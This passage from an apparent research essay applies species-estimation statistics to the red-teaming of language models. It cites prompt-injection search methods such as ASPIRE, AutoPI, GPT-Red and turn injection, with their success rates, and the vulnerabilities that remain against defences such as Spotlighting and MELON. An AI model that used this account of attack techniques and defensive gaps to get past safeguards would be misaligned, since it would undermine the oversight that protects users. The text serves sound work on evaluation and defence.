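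Dividing the work causes the opposite error. If one team tries only role-play and the other only code, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes a case of this in mathematical texts. An earlier experiment searched for citations by label and by name, but an author normally uses one or the other, so few citations appeared on both lists.

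### From software to language models

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since Eick and colleagues applied it to the defects that different inspectors found in the same program. Good-Turing and Chao1 came to software testing through *fuzzing*, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as the discovery of species. A species might be a branch of the program's code or a type of crash, and one input can belong to several species.

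In this framework, $n$ counts all inputs, not only failures. If the 200 failures in the example came from a million runs, the chance that the next run reveals a new route to failure is about 18 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to project this risk as testing continues. There is less agreement on which estimator works best, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) compares 12 of them.

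The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* extends the idea to tests that find no vulnerability. The tester counts something that every input has, such as the branches of code it runs. If any crash would involve a new branch, the next input is no more likely to cause a crash than to reach a new branch. This argument does not carry over easily to language models, because a harmful answer runs the same code as a harmless one. A tester could count topics or internal features instead, but a failure might involve only familiar ones.

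Such estimates are rare in work on language models, and the closest examples are not about red teaming. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed form of Good-Turing to estimate how many theorems a model could name beyond those already in its outputs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses synthetic data to study capture-recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. It cites VSAT, a method for estimating how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is.

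Readers can make this calculation from some published results. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini took 98 distinct paths in 100 attempts to break into the same system. At least 96 of those paths must have appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt would take a new path is 96% or 97%. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into the system in 85% of its runs, compared with 56% for GPT-4o-mini, but the paper warns that Flash-Lite might miss attacks that combine information from several services. Grouping the paths by the weakness they exploit could give far fewer routes.

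### How the estimates go wrong

**Copied attacks.** Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that failures are independent, but the Gray Swan competition included nearly identical attacks, which were not. If every attacker submitted each success twice with small changes, no route would appear only once, and the estimated missing probability would be zero. Counting attackers instead of attacks would help here too, unless the attackers had copied one another. *STADS* notes a related problem with guided searches, in which the results of past tests determine which tests are run next.

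Both estimates are sensitive to how failures are grouped, because they depend heavily on the routes seen once, which are the easiest to create by mistake. Suppose a labeller wrongly gives ten of the 200 failures, all from common routes, a new route each. Routes seen once rise from 18 to 28, and known routes from 40 to 50. The estimated missing probability then rises from 9% to 14%, and the Chao1 estimate of total routes from 60 to 99. Grouping failures by exact text could put every failure in its own route, which would make the estimated missing probability 100%.

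Coarser groups are usually easier to apply consistently. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 label successful prompt injections three times each, using a taxonomy with 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The average overlap between two sets of labels was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The missing probability applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. If a red team never tries images, a low estimate doesn't cover failures that images trigger. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) simulates collections of 200 tools for AI agents, some of which have permissions that would let them leak data over the web, by email or through files. When most of the excess permissions involved email or files, testing only for web leaks found 30% of the collections vulnerable,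 while testing for all three kinds found 99%. Repeating the web test would make the 30% more precise but wouldn't reveal the other leaks. Importance sampling has the same problem when its proposal distribution never reaches a second failure region.

### An attacker looks for the missing routes

The 9% is reassuring only if each route keeps producing the same share of failures. Suppose the developer closes all 40 routes that testing found, and ordinary users see 91% fewer failures. An attacker who knows all 60 routes, finds them equally easy to use and tries five at random still has an 88% chance of picking at least one that works. An attacker who has read the test report can skip the 40 closed routes.

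A general search can also miss how weak a model is against a particular technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker used only *turn injection*, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's structure, the model withstood the attacks in 36% of scenarios.

Testing could in principle find every route if the number of routes is finite. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves that if there are $N$ attacks, each open attack has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of being found in every round, and repairs last, then the chance that any attack remains open after $t$ rounds is at most

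$$N(1-\epsilon)^t.$$

If each of 60 routes has at least an $\epsilon = 1\%$ chance of being found in each round, about 700 rounds reduce the chance of missing any of them to at most 5%. But if the testers never look in the right place for one of the routes, $\epsilon$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Nobody can rule this out from the list of routes already found.

### Searching for success or for variety

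Automated attackers usually get a reward for each success, which trains them to repeat whatever works. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model this way while training the defender to resist it. Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each harmful request and measured their variety by how far apart they were in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. After 24 updates, the spread fell to between 61% and 63% of its original value in three runs. Meanwhile, the success rate of the first attack against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The spread increased at first in two of the runs, so a check early in training would have missed the narrowing.

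Quality-diversity methods keep a collection of different attacks instead of a single best one. Rainbow Teaming, for example, looks for a good attack for every combination of risk category and attack style. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains several attackers because a single attacker tends to settle on a few methods. Another approach uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If two attacks have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, a search for the maximum keeps only the first, while a generative flow network would produce them in a ratio of 9 to 8.

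If such a sampler's reward measures only success at causing failures, the route it samples most often may hardly ever occur in normal use. If the reward is instead a run's probability in normal use, set to zero for runs that do not fail, a perfectly trained sampler would be the ideal proposal for importance sampling, and its output would be a suitable sample for a Good-Turing estimate. In practice, training can still miss a route, and the estimate would then miss it too.

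#### Distinct failures for the same effort

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) splits an automated search for prompt injections between an "explore" expert, which looks for new vulnerabilities, and an "exploit" expert, which works on promising ones. It counts each combination of harmful consequence, injection method and place of injection as one vulnerability.

| Search | Successful tests | Distinct vulnerabilities |
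|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploring alone found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as exploiting alone, with a slightly lower success rate. Combining the two found the most vulnerabilities and had the highest success rate, though part of its lead may come from having two experts propose tests in each round. Each vulnerability cost between $0.23 and $2.00 to find, depending on the attacking model and the benchmark. The 96 vulnerabilities involved only six injection methods, so the number of routes is 96 if each vulnerability counts as a route, or six if routes are grouped by method.

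Damianakis and Psounis compared two strategies with the same limit of 529 attempts per scenario. One repeatedly reworked a strong existing attack and broke 67% of the scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques in their taxonomy. The other tried every sub-technique in turn and then reworked the failures. It broke only 43% of the scenarios but succeeded with 31 techniques. The first strategy found no new techniques after attempt 100, even though at least 11 others worked.

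The second strategy's advantage over other attackers shrinks in samples of equal size. It succeeded with 31 techniques, and the best of three rival attackers with 22. But a longer list of successes tends to contain more techniques, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker, a method called *rarefaction*. The second strategy then averaged 22.9 techniques and the best rival 20.4. The two researchers also wrote the taxonomy that guided the search. When they measured variety by embedding distance instead of counting techniques, one of the rivals did as well or better over all the scenarios.

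These results allow a rough trial of capture-recapture. The sweep found 31 techniques and the three rivals together found 28, with 25 in common, so all 34 techniques in the taxonomy worked for at least one attacker. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 34.7. The close match does not rule out other techniques, because the labels could not record any that were missing from the taxonomy.

### Training against varied failures

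Developers train new models on the attacks that red teams find, so a narrow search can leave a model with narrow defences. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) that added generated attacks to a model's training. These attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper proposes rewarding the attacker for strategies that its earlier attacks do not already cover. In a jailbreak study they also cite, models resisted unseen attacks better when the same amount of training data covered a wider range of skills.

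Fixing one route to failure can also make another more likely. In a report that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Anthropic found that teaching early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

OpenAI tries to keep its attacks varied by changing the target. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) train an attacker against a population of defenders that are learning at the same time. Once the defenders resist an attack, it stops earning a reward and the attacker has to find another. Wallace and colleagues report that this kind of training also improves a defender's robustness on tests held out from training. Tava's attacker narrowed its range of attacks even though its defender was learning, perhaps because it faced only one defender. According to Damianakis and Psounis,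 GPT-Red also settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

The evidence favours varied training, but it does not show how much variety is enough. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on their own attacks. A direct test would be to train copies of a model on equally large sets of attacks that cover 5, 15 and 30 techniques, then attack each copy with techniques left out of all three sets.

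### Closing the largest route

Good-Turing and Chao1 do not show whether one route dominates. In the 200-failure example, the 14 routes seen more than twice could divide their 166 failures in many ways without changing either estimate. The table compares two cases, one where a single route has 120 of those failures and one where each route has 11 or 12. It assumes that each repair works completely and affects only one route.

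| | One route has 120 failures | 14 routes have 11 or 12 each |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of routes, from observed shares | 2.7 | 20 |
| Failures removed by closing the largest route | 60% | 6% |
| Routes to close to halve the failures | 1 | 9 |
| Unseen routes' share of failures after closing the largest | 22% | 10% |
| Failures removed by closing all 40 known routes | 91% | 91% |

When one route dominates, the first repair removes most of the failure probability, so the unseen routes' share of what remains more than doubles. A tester should therefore estimate the missing probability again after a large repair.

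Defences that lower the attack success rate by similar amounts can close different numbers of routes. When He and colleagues ran ASPIRE against three defences, averaged over two benchmarks, Spotlighting and MELON both lowered the success rate from 45% to about 41%, but Spotlighting removed 7% of the distinct vulnerabilities and MELON removed 19%. PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, to 36%, but removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities. All six injection methods still worked against each defence.

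A clean retest provides little evidence about the rare failures that remain. If the original 200 failures came from a million runs, closing all 40 known routes leaves a rate of about 18 in a million. A retest of 520 runs would then find no failure 99% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how far a clean result should change a tester's beliefs. By that formula, it would take about 77,000 clean runs to double the odds that the true rate is 9 in a million rather than 18.

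### What a test report should state

Testers reporting the 200 failures could begin by stating that they found them in a million randomly chosen conversations, a rate of 2 in 10,000 (95% interval 1.7 to 2.3 in 10,000). They should give the rule for counting an answer as a failure because, as Kaur points out, a stricter judge changes the rate being measured. They should then explain how they grouped the failures into routes, say whether they chose the grouping rule before seeing the failures, and list each route's share. A reader can use the full list to calculate the effective number of routes and see what closing the largest would achieve.

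The report should give both the missing probability, about 9% (3% to 15%), and the number of missing routes, about 20 (7 to 63). Reporting only the probability would make the test look nearly complete to someone worried about attackers, while reporting only the number of routes would exaggerate the risk to ordinary users. The report should also say which kinds of input the test left out, since neither figure covers them.

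Existing lists of metrics omit most of the information needed to estimate how much remains unfound. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the number of unique vulnerabilities found per unit of time, the number of threat categories covered, severity, false positives, reproducibility and novelty. None of these metrics estimates how many vulnerabilities the search missed. Reporting how many vulnerabilities were found exactly once and how many exactly twice would take one more line.

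A red team searches for failures deliberately, so it cannot report how often each one occurs in ordinary use. It can report the number of attempts and successes for each technique, the number of attackers who found it, and the overlap between the findings of teams that worked separately. Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting results for each class of technique, so that readers can see which classes a claim of robustness depends on.

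If the team found nothing, the weight of that result depends on the team's record against other models. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead breaks 85% of safe models, and still 90% of unsafe ones, even five independent failed attempts are weaker evidence of safety than that single failure.
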